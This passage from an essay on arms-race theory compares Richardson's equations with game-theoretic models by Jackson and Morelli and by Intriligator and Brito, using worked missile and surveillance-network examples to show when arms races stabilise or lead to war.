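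The results change if armies have to be paid for again each year. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, let two countries choose their forces simultaneously and then decide whether to fight. If the costs of war are neither very high nor very low, the two can't stay matched, because one could always save money by trimming its forces slightly without becoming worth attacking. So each country varies its forces unpredictably between dove, deterrent and hawk levels. Hawks are never attacked and go to war when they meet doves, which never attack. Deterrent levels lie in between and are just high enough to keep hawks from attacking. Two identical countries therefore often have unequal forces, whereas in Richardson's equations the gap between identical countries always closes.

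Jackson and Morelli also find that wars become rarer when extra arms improve the odds of winning more, because the two countries' choices then offset each other more often. In Fearon's symmetric model, the same change makes war more likely because it lengthens the race to safety. Which result applies depends largely on whether the forces resemble soldiers on yearly pay or weapons that last for decades.

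### Safety in large arsenals

A runaway race does not have to end in war if large arsenals make an attack irrational. Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, argued this for nuclear missiles. *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* sets out their starting point. Each government knows a level of damage above which it would not start a war, and a lower level below which it would still consider one. Between these levels is a grey area in which it has no plan to attack but is not firmly deterred.

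In the missile example from the previous section, each attacking missile destroys half an enemy missile on average, 200 surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack, and a government would risk attacking if it expected no more than 50 enemy missiles to survive.

| Missiles on each side | Left after a full attack | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | Either side might attack |
| 300 | 150 | Grey area |
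| 500 | 250 | Each side deters the other |

The region of mutual deterrence starts at 400 missiles each and includes every pair of arsenals that would leave both sides with at least 200 after an attack. If both sides build up from 80 missiles to 500, they move from danger to safety, and disarming back to 80 reverses this. Intriligator and Brito conclude that an arms race can lead to peace and a disarming race to war. The route also matters, because if A reached 500 while B still had 80, A could destroy all of B's missiles.

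Better missiles have a different effect from more missiles. If each missile destroyed an average of 0.9 enemy missiles, a side that fired all 500 of its missiles first would leave the other with only 50 of its 500. Either side might then attack, even though neither had added any weapons. Intriligator and Brito therefore find that a race to improve weapons can make a crisis less stable. Richardson's equations cannot represent this, because in them 500 missiles on each side are simply more threatening than 80.

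In 1986, *Arms Races and War Initiation* presented two sets of alternatives to the Intriligator-Brito model, with different assumptions about when governments attack and what a nuclear war would be like. In most of these models, arms races are unlikely to produce a stable peace. Near-complete disarmament is still hazardous if security depends on being able to hurt an attacker, but mutual cuts to moderate levels don't raise the risk of war and may well reduce it. In at least one model, there may be no pair of arsenals that produces mutual deterrence.

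The disagreement is largely about the thresholds. If 20 surviving missiles were enough to deter, the two sides in the table would already be safe with 80 each. Racing to 500 would gain them nothing, and they could return to 80 without danger. Both camps in the argument agree that the same number of weapons can be safe or dangerous depending on what would survive an attack. Intriligator and Brito's case for large arsenals also assumes that only a very large retaliation deters, and it requires both sides to get through the lower levels without a war.

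### Increasing returns

Brito and Intriligator asked in 1999 whether new technology meant the end of what they called the Richardson paradigm. As Smith summarises their argument, Richardson implicitly assumed constant or declining returns, meaning that each extra pound spent on arms adds no more military strength than the last. New military technologies may bring increasing returns, so that each extra pound adds more.

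Military spending can have increasing returns. Half a surveillance network, for example, may be almost useless, while a finished one can serve a larger force at little extra cost. Under these conditions, a government tends to buy all or nothing. The derivation of Richardson's equations from quadratic costs assumes the opposite of increasing returns, so a government in that model responds to a small change in its rival's arms with a small change in its own.

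Suppose such a network costs £60 million. Having one when the rival doesn't is worth £40 million, and lacking one when the rival has it costs £100 million. If neither side has a network, building one loses £20 million, so neither builds. If both have one, giving it up would save £60 million but cost £100 million, so both keep it. Both situations are equilibria, and the second leaves each side £60 million worse off. A treaty that scraps both networks would save this money and would hold without enforcement, because neither side would want to be the first to build again. In Richardson's equations, by contrast, two sides in a stable balance would drift back to their old arms levels after such a treaty.

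A price change can have an equally abrupt effect. If the network's cost falls to £35 million, building first becomes profitable, and both sides go from no network to one each. In Richardson's model, a small change in a coefficient moves a stable equilibrium only slightly, unless the two sides are already close to the threshold for a runaway arms race.

Increasing returns also favour whoever is ahead. Smith reports Brito and Intriligator's point that the dominant power becomes even more dominant in its chosen technology, which gives others a reason to choose a different one, such as terrorist attacks. An analyst who compared the two sides only by their satellites or aircraft would wrongly conclude that the weaker side had stopped competing.

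"End" is probably too strong. Countries can still add infantry and artillery shells in small amounts, and each addition brings about as much military strength as the last. Brito and Intriligator's objection is most serious for systems that have a high initial cost and work only when complete.

### The model near an equilibrium

The best defence of Richardson's equations is that they are a first approximation to a large class of more complicated models. Suppose A's true rate of arming is some function R(x, y), which may reflect fear, calculation or both. If R is smooth, a small enough piece of it is nearly flat. Near an equilibrium, with u and v as the distances of x and y from it, this gives:

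du/dt ≈ kv − au

Here k is how much R rises when B adds one unit, and a is how much R falls when A adds one. These are Richardson's coefficients, but they now describe how the two sides behave around one particular equilibrium. The coefficient k may be negative.

Suppose A's reaction to B is 60y/(y + 50) instead of 0.3y, in £ million per year, so it can never exceed 60. At an equilibrium where B has £50 million, the slope of this curve is exactly 0.3. If B moves to £55 million, the straight-line approximation around that equilibrium gives a reaction of 31.5, and the true figure is 31.4. At £100 million the approximation gives 45 and the true figure is 40. At £500 million the approximation gives 165 and the true figure is 55.

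This defence holds only if the two sides are close to an equilibrium and stay close. Their behaviour there must be smooth, with no threshold nearby at which one of them gives up, adopts a new technology or attacks. Their responses must depend on current levels of arms, without long delays, and their beliefs, aims and technology must stay the same. ab must also be clearly different from kl, because when they are almost equal, the small terms left out of the approximation can decide whether the levels settle.

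The bargaining example meets these conditions at some levels of A's arms but not at others. When A has about £40 million of arms, B adds two-thirds of a pound for every pound A adds, and a constant reaction to A's level describes this exactly. But when A goes from £74 million to £76 million, B drops from £49 million to zero, and an analyst who knew only the two budgets could not have predicted this from B's earlier behaviour.

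The equations therefore work best for a settled rivalry between two cautious governments whose budgets change modestly each year. They work much less well for a runaway race, because an unstable equilibrium drives arms levels away from the region where the approximation works. The equations may correctly show in the first few years that a race has begun, but they are a poor guide to how high it will go, and they include no decision that could end it in an agreement, a surrender or a war.
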